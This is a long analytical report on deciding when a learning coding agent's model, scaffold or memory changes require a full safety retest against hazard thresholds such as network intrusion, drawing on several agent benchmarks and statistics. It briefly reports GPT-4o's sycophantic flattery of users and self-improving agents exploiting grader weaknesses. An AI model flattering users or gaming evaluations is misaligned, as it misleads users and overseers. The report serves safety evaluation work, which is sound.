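| Web portals | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Mean of the four | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the base model accounts for the largest share of the variation in results, and the scaffold and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter. On the data workflows, run-to-run variation was larger than the model's share. Even the best pair of model and scaffold solved only about 10% of those tasks, so a few lucky runs could change the estimated shares. Hazard tests with few successes probably have the same problem.

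These shares depend on which models and scaffolds are in the comparison. Wang and colleagues also divide how much scores vary across scaffolds, with the model fixed, by how much they vary across models, with the scaffold fixed. On the long patient histories this ratio is 0.64 with all five models, so the model matters more, but 1.45 with only the three in their main results, so the scaffold matters more. They point out that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reported 7.8 for three leading models on software tasks. A developer replacing one model with its successor shouldn't expect 57.5% of a gain to come from the model.

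An interaction's share of variance can also be smaller than its share of a gain. On its old base model, the coding agent scores 20 with neither change, 26 with the new scaffold, 30 with the new notes and 50 with both. The interaction accounts for 14 of the 30 points gained, or 47%, but only 10% of the variance, compared with 33% for the scaffold and 57% for memory. The 11.9% in *MedicalHarness* therefore doesn't show that interactions are minor.

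Wang and colleagues also found that, on clinical calculation and the long histories, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often a run ended with any answer. The gap in answer rates between the best and worst scaffold reached 0.54. On questions that every scaffold answered, the gap in scores was only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of the ten comparisons. Knowing how a scaffold raises scores seems useful for choosing hazard tests. A scaffold that stops the agent from running out of time could help with almost any long task, including an intrusion, while one that only improves the format of the answer file probably won't.

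In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold and removed one mechanism at a time. The effect depended on the task and the model. Without summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on web portal tasks fell by 0.39, because the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs. On clinical calculation, the same removal made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues had deliberately set a low limit so that summaries would be needed. In the five commercial and open-source scaffolds, with their normal limits, summarization ran in only 2% to 5% of episodes. Removing a mechanism that rarely runs will show almost no effect, even if the mechanism would matter a great deal in a longer task.

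### Switching memory on and off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures the contribution of memory by itself. It has 204 tasks in 26 families. In most families, early tasks teach the agent something and later ones check whether it uses what it learned. In one family, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source note. A later task asks it to share a note with the people who should have it, without repeating the rule. Every task starts in a fresh session, so the agent can carry over only what it has stored.

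Each later task runs twice, once with access to what the agent stored (notes, skills it wrote for itself and records of past sessions) and once without. The model, scaffold, prompt, tools, grader and seed stay the same. The difference is the gain from memory, measured by removing memory from the current system. Xue and colleagues don't use the agent's first attempt as the baseline, because that would compare different tasks. They also include tasks with irrelevant or outdated information, to check that a gain doesn't come from a shortcut. They call the design a strong control but not proof of cause.

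Adding memory improved the scores of all seven base models when the scaffold was Hermes, an open-source personal agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.57 without memory and between 0.66 and 0.75 with it. Scores for recalling a fact or preference rose by 0.23 to 0.37, but scores for reusing a procedure with several steps rose by only 0.03 to 0.19. A developer choosing hazard tests needs this breakdown, because an intrusion probably depends more on remembered procedures than on a user's preferences.

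The gain also depended on the scaffold. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the model throughout, memory raised the score by 0.13 on Hermes and 0.12 on ZeroClaw but lowered it by 0.08 on Agent-Zero. These scaffolds differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which feature was responsible. But a measurement of memory's contribution applies only to the scaffold used in the test.

Xue and colleagues then made five changes to how Hermes reads and writes its memory, and called the result Hermes+. On tasks that require replacing outdated information, each change on its own altered memory's gain by between −0.07 and +0.04. Those five effects add up to −0.10, but making all five changes together raised the gain by 0.12, from 0.12 to 0.24. The combined result had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs, so part of the rise may be luck. Averaged over all kinds of task, the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15,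 an increase that Xue and colleagues say is smaller than the variation between runs.

One of the five changes shows why a developer should look at the scores as well as the gains. It makes the agent check its stored information before acting on a task that depends on it. This raised the average gain from memory from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest rise from any single change, but the score with memory on fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain grew only because the score with memory off fell even further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. The score matters for a safety assessment because the action line is a score, and an agent can move away from that line while memory's contribution grows.

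The benchmark has other limits. Models generated all of the tasks, which the researchers then checked. Nothing an agent learns in one task family carries over to another, though it would for a programmer's agent. A safety violation sets the task's score to zero, so notes that made an agent both more capable and more reckless could lower its score.

Xue and colleagues switch memory off by removing access to everything the agent has stored, which measures the whole contribution of memory. A developer who borrows the method to find out how much the agent has gained since its assessment should instead restore the old memory snapshot, which has 6 notes rather than the current 46.

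Either way, the model then has less text, which could itself affect the score. In their customer-service experiments, Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a useful plan with shuffled policy text of the same length. Over 265 matched comparisons, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 points more than the shuffled text did, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. For the coding agent, the equivalent test would replace the 40 new notes with 40 notes of similar length from an unrelated project. If the score falls as far as it does with the old snapshot, the gain came from the notes' content.

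## Check whether the parts interact too strongly to be judged apart

Machine-learning engineers have a principle that "changing anything changes everything," which, taken literally, would rule out retesting one component alone. The principle comes from experience with models that predict from many input signals. Training mixes these signals, so when one shifts, or an engineer adds or drops one, the best weights for all the others may change. The same goes for hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. An engineer who improves one input therefore can't assume the others will keep working as before.

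In a deployed agent, the parts interact mostly in the context window, where a new paragraph of instructions could change how the model uses an old note.

The developer can't tell from the principle how large such effects are. The developer can judge the new scaffold and the notes separately if the scaffold changes the value of the notes by half a point, but not if their interaction produces 14 of the 38 points gained, as in the invented scores for the coding agent. Several groups have measured interactions in agents, with mixed results.

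### Five parts in 32 combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu, a data scientist at Amazon, built a question-answering agent from five parts and tested every combination. Each part is a block of a few hundred characters in the model's instructions. The tool block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The other four contain instructions to plan the search, keep track of the facts found, write out reasoning in a set format, and reflect after each step on whether the model is closer to an answer. Liu calls the fact-tracking block "memory", but the facts are kept for only one question, so in the coding agent all five parts would belong to the scaffold.

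The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Over ten random seeds of 100 questions each, the agent with only tools scored 0.233 and the agent with all five parts scored 0.177. Tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten seeds. The nine other combinations with tools that Liu tried also averaged lower than tools alone, though four of the differences were small enough to be luck.

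Reflection had opposite effects on two sizes of model. In a single run of every combination of parts, adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70B version's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Averaged over ten seeds, the small model's score still fell, but by only 0.04. Liu ran the large model on only one seed, in compressed form, and cautions that two models can't establish a trend. Still, a developer who had measured reflection on the small model and then upgraded could have wrongly expected it to lower the large model's score too.

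The best combination also depended on the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8B model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection together, at 43% correct. Tools alone got 22% and all five parts together got 24%. Adding reflection to tools hurt the score on HotpotQA but raised it from 22% to 33% on GSM8K. (Liu states elsewhere that adding any single part to tools lowers the GSM8K score, which these figures contradict.) An attribution measured on bug repairs may also be a poor guide to the same part's effect in a network intrusion.

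The effects also vary between questions, which the averages don't show. Liu looked at 19 HotpotQA questions that the tools-only agent answered well and the five-part agent failed. No single block accounted for the failures. On 13 of the 19, adding at least one block did no harm, while adding another made the agent fail. The order of the blocks also mattered. In a preliminary test using the same text, the best ordering of planning and tools scored 62% higher than the worst.

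### The case for judging parts separately

The same experiment supplies the best evidence against taking the principle literally. Liu fitted a model with no interactions to the 32 HotpotQA scores:

predicted score = baseline + the effects of whichever parts are present

The model without interaction terms explained 91.6% of the variance. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised that only to 93.7% and made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. Its score on those fell from 0.872 to 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess the value of each component independently.

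That conclusion seems too strong. Most of the 91.6% comes from whether the agent has tools. The 16 combinations with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without average 0.043, and this difference alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. The separate effects of the other four parts explain only about two fifths of the rest. Liu also points out that the tool block contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it scored lower partly because they failed to submit their work.

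When a developer retests a coding agent, both the old scaffold and the new one have tools. The difference between them is more like a change of instructions than the addition of tools, and the model with no interactions fits differences of that size much less well.

But much of the remaining variation could be noise. In the single run of all 32 combinations, tools alone scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 and adding reflection lowered it by 0.072, so without an interaction, adding both should have lowered it to 0.145. The actual score was 0.271, a gap of 0.126. The ten-seed averages are 0.233 for tools alone, 0.215 with structured reasoning, 0.193 with reflection and 0.220 with both, which give a gap of 0.045. About two thirds of the apparent interaction disappeared with more runs. Some of Liu's more striking examples, in which a part hurts one combination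 and helps another, come from the single run, and none of the 20 largest is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of comparisons.

The effect also vanished on the strongest model Liu tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five parts. Liu suggests that redundant parts hurt more capable models less. The questions left room for the combinations to differ, since the 70B model reached 0.441 on them. Perhaps Haiku already plans and checks its work without being told, so the extra paragraphs change nothing.

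These tests are small compared with what a deployed agent does. Apart from Haiku, no model had more than 70 billion weights. The agent could take at most four steps per question and write at most 256 tokens (word fragments) at each. Liu lists the absence of long, multi-step agent work as a limitation, and an intrusion is that kind of work.

### Changing the whole scaffold on stronger models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used newer models and harder tasks. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five commercial models in three scaffolds. ReAct, the simplest, alternates between reasoning and acting in one loop. Planner-Actor-Rater uses separate roles to break down the task, act, and review progress. In the third scaffold, the model writes a complete plan, then carries it out under a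 fresh prompt. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times each.

The largest gap within one model was 28 percentage points, on the Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a fault in handling web pages, most of them on the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had different tools (a browser instead of web search, and no text editor), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop's structure. Starace kept the models' extended reasoning off throughout, but many deployments would leave it on.

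A scaffold can have a large effect without interacting with the model. If Planner-Actor-Rater had added 28 points to every model, a developer could have measured the scaffold once and reused the number after a model upgrade. Instead, the gain depended on the model. With the faulty runs excluded, switching from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater on Level 2 added 28 points for Opus 4.7, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 19 for Haiku 4.5, but only 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. Starace tested the hypothesis that the scaffolds have the same effect on all five models and firmly rejected it, however the faulty runs were treated.

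Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, this held on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Haiku 4.5 is also the model on which Liu's effect vanished. Its score hardly changed when Liu added paragraphs of instructions, but it changed by up to 26 points when Starace replaced the scaffold. Liu's result for Haiku is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a scaffold release that changes the control loop or the tools.

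Zhang and colleagues report even wider gaps on public leaderboards between scaffolds running the same model. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. The gap between the same two scaffolds was also 34 points for GPT-5 Medium, and nearly 48 for o4-mini. But scaffolds on public leaderboards are built by different teams and differ in many ways, so these gaps don't show which feature mattered.

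Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, pairing each of three models of similar strength with each of three increasingly elaborate scaffolds. Every step up in scaffold raised every model's score, but by different amounts. Moving from the middle scaffold to the most elaborate one added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

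Zhang and colleagues emphasise that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the models never differed by more than 5 points within a scaffold and each score averages only two runs.

### A courier's memory and the way it reasons

Memory and scaffold are the two parts of the coding agent that strengthen each other. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied a similar pair in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. In one of their tests, DeliveryBench, the agent is a food courier in a simulated city. It must accept orders, charge its scooter and meet deadlines, and it is scored on its hourly profit in dollars.

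The simplest memory pastes recent steps back into the prompt. ChatDB keeps the history in a database that the agent can search. MemoryBank stores the raw history along with summaries and general lessons, such as not accepting a long trip on a nearly empty battery. Chen and colleagues combined each of these memories with several ways of reasoning, including ReAct, chain of thought (the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an action), Plan-and-Solve (it writes a plan and follows it) and debate (several copies of the model argue before acting).

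The table shows how much hourly profit changed when a better-organised memory replaced the simplest one, for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. These changes are calculated from the profits Chen and colleagues report.

| Reasoning method | MemoryBank, 27B model | MemoryBank, 9B model | ChatDB, 27B model | ChatDB, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +16.1 | −5.2 | +10.3 | +7.2 |
| Chain of thought | +16.1 | +6.9 | −4.3 | −1.4 |
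| Plan-and-Solve | +15.3 | −5.2 | −0.2 | −9.6 |
| Debate | +7.6 | +3.0 | +4.8 | +5.8 |

In the first column, MemoryBank is worth about $16 an hour with three of the four methods. A developer who had measured it with ReAct could have predicted its value with Plan-and-Solve almost exactly. The values in the other columns are less consistent. On the smaller model, MemoryBank helps with two methods and hurts with the other two, and the value of ChatDB changes sign from row to row on both models. Finding that one memory system adds about the same value with most methods on one model doesn't show that another memory system will.

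The profits are averages of at most three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The paper seems to contain a copying error, since one of its tables lists the 9B model's profits under GPT-5 mini's name. The differences for GPT-5 mini elsewhere in the paper are large enough that some noise wouldn't erase them. MemoryBank raised that model's profit from $8.54 to $30.67 with ReAct and from $6.18 to $26.78 with Plan-and-Solve, but its effect was weaker and less consistent with chain of thought.

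Chen and colleagues use two logs to suggest how a memory can get in the way of planning. In the first, each remembered step brought back the full instructions and the city map. With four minutes left on an order, the agent set off for a restaurant 1.3 kilometres away, although collecting and delivering the food needed more than seven and a half minutes. In the second, where the memory held short summaries, the agent worked out how long it needed to charge its scooter while still meeting a 16-minute deadline. Chen and colleagues think the repeated text crowded out the arithmetic, though two logs can't prove this.

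They also found an interaction between memory and training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on deliveries using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. With ReAct, MemoryBank raised the untrained model's profit from $0.00 to $2.90 an hour but lowered the trained model's from $5.62 to $4.03. When they instead used a training method in which the model regularly summarised its own history, MemoryBank raised profit from $5.83 to $7.07. The model's size and design were the same in all three cases. If the coding agent's provider trains its model further, the 46 notes in memory could become more or less useful without anyone editing them.

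### Several changes inside one new model

A new base model is one entry in the change record, but it may include many changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments to its training process independently, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model for launch.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

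The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

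OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and the case is weaker evidence of an interaction than the experiments above. OpenAI's account doesn't give sycophancy scores for the model with each change alone and with all of them together. The thumbs-up reward might have caused most of the sycophancy by itself, and OpenAI might have missed this when it tested that change alone.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its scores on the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Testing all the changes together can reveal a bad interaction only if one of the tests measures the behaviour that goes wrong.

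### Comparing the sum of single gains with the total

The simplest check is to add up the gains from each change made alone and compare the sum with the gain from making all the changes together. With three changes, this takes five configurations: the assessed one, one for each change alone, and the current one. Some changes strengthen one another if the sum is well below the total gain, and they overlap or interfere with each other if it is well above. For the coding agent, the individual gains add up to 20 points and the total gain is 38, so the parts clearly don't act separately on that suite.

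A sum that matches the total is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because interactions can cancel. If the scaffold and notes together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, while the new model and the notes add 10 fewer because their effects overlap, the sum will still equal the total and the developer won't notice either interaction.

Two changes can also appear to interfere with each other when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of the bugs, and each of two changes halves its failures whether or not the other is present. Either change alone raises the score to 90%, and both together raise it to 95%. The separate gains add up to 20 points, but the combined gain is 15 because of the ceiling at 100%. Choosing a monitoring suite on which the agent scores nearer the middle of the scale avoids most of this problem.

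### The old-new cross

When the parts' separate effects don't add up to the total change, the developer can test the two most suspect parts in all four combinations of old and new versions. Everything else should stay at the version users now run. A pair is suspect if each part made a much bigger difference when removed from the current agent than when added to the assessed one, or if one part clearly feeds the other, as a scaffold does when it decides which notes to load. Zhang and colleagues call a two-by-two grid the minimal valid design for separating the effects of model and scaffold. They require the task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules to be the same in all four cells.

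For the coding agent's scaffold and notes, with the new base model in place, the four scores are:

| | Old notes | New notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 24% | 36% |
| New scaffold | 31% | 58% |

The new notes add 12 points on the old scaffold and 27 on the new one, so the interaction is 15 points.

An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines the random error of four scores instead of two. For a suite of pass-or-fail tasks, with p as the score in a cell (written as a fraction) and n as the number of runs in it, a rough margin of error is:

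margin = 2 × √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells)

With fifty tasks and three repeats, n is 150 and the margin is 15.2 points. The measured interaction is 15 points, so the range is from just below zero to about 30, and the developer can't quite rule out an interaction of zero. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. An interaction estimated from too few runs can shrink, as Liu's gap did.

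The formula wrongly treats all the runs as independent. A hard bug is hard in every cell, so using the same tasks in all four cells cancels some of the noise, while running one task three times gives less information than running three different tasks. The method that Starace used for scaffold gaps accounts for both effects. The developer draws fifty tasks at random from the original fifty, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each drawn task together across the four cells. They calculate the interaction from that set, repeat both steps several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

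If that range is narrow and close to zero, the developer can reasonably judge the two parts separately on the monitoring suite. A wide range that includes zero shows only that the test was too small to tell whether the parts interact strongly. Developers may confuse the two results because neither is statistically significant.

Given Liu's results on two sets of questions, the developer shouldn't assume that the hazard tests would give the same answer, so it's worth running the cross on a few of those too. The developer should pick tasks in which one part could plausibly use what the other provides. For the coding agent, these might be ten intrusion tasks in which the new file-search tool could find the server login saved in the notes. The agent might solve none of the ten with the old scaffold, none with the new scaffold and old notes, and three with the new scaffold and new notes. Ten tasks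 are too few for a precise estimate, but the traces of the three successes would show whether the agent had searched for the login and used it.

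## Choose between a component retest and a whole-system retest

A component retest is safe enough if the agent was so far from the action line that no likely gain could have moved it across, but risky if the agent was close. The developer therefore has to compare the gain with the safety margin, and may also want to weigh the cost of the extra tests against the harm they could prevent.

### Adding the gain to the last hazard score

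The margin form of the decision rule is a short sum. Choose a component retest only if:

last hazard score + largest plausible gain < action line

The gain is the difference in score between the configuration that the testers assessed and the one that users have now, so it includes any interactions. Suppose the coding agent scored 30% on a hazard test at its assessment, and the action line is 50%. Assume for now that the base model hasn't changed and that each point gained on the monitoring suite adds one point on the hazard test. In the eight-configuration experiment, the new notes alone added 10 points, and the new notes and new scaffold together added 30.

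If only the notes have changed, the sum is 40 and a component retest of memory is reasonable. If the scaffold has changed too, the sum is 60, and the developer should run a whole-system retest.

Adding up the separate gains leaves out the interaction, so in the second case a developer would get 46, which seems to allow a narrow retest. The safest way to measure the gain is to run both the assessed configuration and the current one and subtract, which needs no attribution. Attribution becomes useful once the sum is below the line, because the developer then has to decide which hazard tests to repeat.

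Each hazard test has its own margin, so the developer needs to add up the scores separately for each test. The agent scored 38% on the network-intrusion tasks, and adding the 10 points from the notes would bring it to 48%.

### How large a gain is plausible

The measured gain is only an estimate, so the rule should use the top of the estimate's range. Suppose the developer ran fifty monitoring tasks three times on each version and got 20% with the old notes and 30% with the new ones. The rough formula used for the old-new cross gives a margin of error of 9.9 points on that 10-point gain. The real gain could be almost 20 points, which would bring the hazard score to the threshold.

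The hazard score has its own error, which could be 9.2 points if the 30% came from 100 runs. Combining the two errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 13.5, which brings the sum to 53.5. Four times as many monitoring runs would lower it only to 50.4, because most of the remaining error is in the hazard score. At that point, more monitoring can't justify a narrow retest.

Real agents are at least this noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the differences. A developer who runs the suite once before a change and once after could see a 3-point gain even if the change had no effect.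 *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which an agent seemed to improve by 0.300 on a scale from 0 to 1. In repeated runs, both versions scored 0.800 every time.

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that would change the decision, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends. That comparison of coding agents on openly available models found that with three runs for each pairing of agent and model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of draws. For the hazard test, the difference that would change the decision is 10 points, the gap between the expected score of 40% and the 30% threshold. For the intrusion tasks it is 2 points, and measuring the gain that precisely would take about 3,700 monitoring runs of each version, so rerunning the intrusion tasks is probably cheaper.

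### An attribution too weak to narrow a retest

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent that plays Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles. Human players win only 16% of games even at the lowest difficulty. The agent gets a fresh prompt for each decision, assembled from separate layers, so the experimenters can switch off one layer without changing the others. Two layers are optional. One holds summaries of past games, which count as memory. The other holds strategy guides that load in matching situations, and these count as part of the scaffold when people write them.

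| Layers switched on | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Neither, with a pared-down prompt | 3 |
| Neither, with the full prompt | 4 |
| Guides written by people | 6 |
| Guides filled in from templates | 6 |
| Guides written by people, and summaries | 6 |

These results can't support the conclusion that the guides added 30 points and the summaries added nothing, so they don't justify dropping every hazard test connected with memory. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for 3 wins against 6. If the guides did nothing, more than a third of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. The 95% ranges for the two win rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. The comparison also changes the prompt. With the same prompt, the result is 4 wins against 6, with a p-value of about 0.66. Cheng and colleagues call the difference directional and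 don't claim that it is significant.

Combining the two ranges by a standard method puts the gain between −12 and +60 points. A gain of 60 would raise a hazard score of 30 to 90, far above the line. The apparent zero effect of the summaries is no more certain. With 6 wins in 10 on both sides, their true effect could be anything from −37 to +37 points, and a rise of 37 would also cross the line.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the developer would need about 42 games per configuration, which is 56 hours of play for each at a median of 80 minutes a game. If the developer can't run that many games, the margin form requires a whole-system retest, because an unclear result doesn't justify testing less.

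Even a firm attribution might not hold after a change of model. Cheng and colleagues built the guides and summaries from games played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then gave the same files to two other models. With the files, Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. These averages come from five games each, and neither model won any.

### When gains don't carry over one for one

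The calculations so far assume that each point gained on the monitoring suite adds one point on the hazard test. The developer can instead calculate the carry-over rate, the number of hazard points added per monitoring point, at which the decision would change. If the margin is 20 hazard points, a gain of 30 monitoring points brings the agent to the threshold at a rate of two thirds, and a gain of 10 does so at a rate of 2.

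The rate can be close to zero. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the largest gains from methods by which agents improve their own prompts, skills, memory or scaffolds. They took the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain and added it to the original agent. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark, that instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically exploited a weakness in the evaluation, such as a grader that gives credit for only one answer format. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations that had such weaknesses and scored the same agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. If the coding agent's new notes mostly record how to satisfy the test script, they probably won't help it break into a network.

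A low average rate doesn't protect against a single dangerous note. The margin form can't detect the login note, whose measured gain is zero, because zero times any rate is zero. The best remedy is to measure the rate directly by running the old-new cross on a few hazard tasks.

The number of attempts also affects the comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An attacker can often try again. If the action line refers to several attempts but the last hazard score allowed only one, much of the apparent safety margin may not exist.

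### Comparing the price of testing with the loss it might prevent

The margin form ignores costs. Suppose a whole-system retest costs $60,000 and a component retest costs $10,000. Either one would catch a crossing that shows up on the component tests, so the extra $50,000 pays only for crossings that appear elsewhere. Three quantities determine what it is worth:

- p is the chance that the agent has crossed the line in a way that only the whole-system retest can find.
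- d is the chance that the whole-system retest finds such a crossing if there is one.
- L is the loss if nobody finds it.

The extra tests prevent an expected loss of p × d × L. They are worth buying when this exceeds their extra cost, which means when:

p > (whole-system cost − component cost) / (d × L)

With L at $2 million and d at 0.8, the break-even value of p is $50,000 / $1,600,000, or 3.1%. By spending $50,000, the developer prevents an expected loss of $160,000 if p is 10%, but only $16,000 if p is 1%.

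The calculation is exact, but its inputs are not, and p is the least certain of them. Few developers will have enough past retests to estimate it. Even a developer who had run 95 whole-system retests in a row, none of which found a crossing that the component tests missed, could only just claim with 95% confidence that p was below 3.1%, and only by assuming that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Developers therefore have to use judgment, but judging whether p is above or below one in 32 is easier than naming an exact figure, and the attribution helps. If the new scaffold and notes strengthen each other on the monitoring suite, a value of p below one in 32 would be hard to defend.

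The formula's break-even p also rises when the hazard tests are poor, because d is low. At a d of 0.4, it is 6.3%. A developer with poor tests would correctly conclude that running them is rarely worthwhile, but should not be reassured by this and needs better tests.

The people harmed by an intrusion usually aren't the ones paying for the tests, so L has to include their losses as well as the developer's, and no agreed figure exists for a death or a failed power grid. The developer can instead calculate how small L would have to be to justify skipping the wider retest. If they put p at 5% and d at 0.8, the component retest makes sense only if a missed crossing would cost less than $1.25 million, and that limit may be too low to defend.

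For these reasons, it seems best to use the cost form only to widen a retest. If the margin sum reaches the action line, the developer has already promised to act at that score, and a low estimate of p shouldn't excuse them from checking whether the agent has reached it. If the sum stays below the line but someone can describe a plausible way for the agent to cross it, such as the login note, the cost form can still justify the full set of tests.

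### A sample of the whole system

A middle option is to run the full component retest and add a sample of the other hazard tests. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* measured how well a sample of questions can estimate the full benchmark score of an agent that answers questions about data. The benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The best method chose each question based on the answers so far. After 200 questions (38.5% of the total), its estimate of the full score was off by 1.03 points on average. The agent's developers adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions covering the range of difficulty, which was off by 1.4 points.

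Suppose a similar sample of the coding agent's hazard tests costs 38.5% of the full price and has a 0.5 chance of finding a crossing that the component tests miss. Both figures are guesses, and expert time may not shrink in proportion. With the other numbers as before, each option has the lowest total cost, counting expected losses, over a different range of p:

| Option | Price | Chance of finding the crossing | Cheapest when p is |
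|---|---|---|---|
| Component retest | $10,000 | 0 | below 2.3% |
| Component retest and sample | $33,100 | 0.5 | between 2.3% and 4.5% |
| Whole-system retest | $60,000 | 0.8 | above 4.5% |

The sampling study doesn't show how often an estimate would put an agent on the wrong side of a threshold, and it lists this as a gap. It used 287 earlier runs to estimate how hard each question was, far more than most developers will have for a hazard test. It also recommends choosing a new sample after material changes to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time.

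One of their methods shortens the retest by skipping questions that the agent has consistently passed or failed and reusing the old results. This would be a mistake for hazard tests, because a dangerous new ability would show up on tasks that the agent has always failed. The sample should include plenty of those tasks.

Testers could also choose the sample based on how the agent's behavior has changed. Muse and colleagues run a few representatives of each group of related tests on the new version, compare the logs with the old ones, and rank the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them. This ranking found the affected groups better than a random order did. They designed the method to detect losses after changes to prompts and models, so a tester looking for new dangers in memory would have to adapt it. For regulated products, Zhou suggests the simpler approach of running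 a small frozen set of high-value cases and past failures in full whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the body of documents changes.

### Small allowances add up

A single change can easily pass the margin test, but a learning agent changes constantly. If each change adds at most 3 points and the developer compares each one with the original 20-point margin, every change passes, however many there have been.

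Wei and colleagues give the arithmetic that prevents this mistake. They study how much worse an agent gets on old tasks as it revises its own scaffold. The total change since any starting point is the sum of the changes at each step, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the loss at each step stays within some limit, the total loss can't exceed the sum of the limits:

total change ≤ limit 1 + limit 2 + ... + limit k

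Their result is about forgetting, but the sum works for any score, whether it rises or falls, so a developer can use it to bound the growth of a hazard score. Wei and colleagues stress that the limits themselves are assumptions, and here they must hold on the hazard test, which nobody reruns after every change.

With an allowance of 3 points for each change, the highest plausible hazard score after six changes is 48. A seventh would raise it to 51 and exceed the 20-point margin, so a whole-system retest is due before the seventh change reaches users. If that retest gives a score of 36, the new margin is 14 points, and the developer can make four more changes before the next retest.

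The limit for each change has to apply to its effect on the configuration that already includes the earlier changes. If the coding agent's new scaffold ships first, it uses 6 points. The new notes then use 24 points, although their effect on the old scaffold was only 10.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for agents that adopt only scaffold changes that pass a statistical check. Under the paper's assumptions, the gains that the check guarantees add up over successive updates. The paper also shows that the average size of the change per task between the first and last version, whether a gain or a loss, can't exceed the sum of the average sizes at each update. The tasks come from the agent's users, so the theorem applies to hazard tests only if the changes on those tests are no larger than on user tasks.

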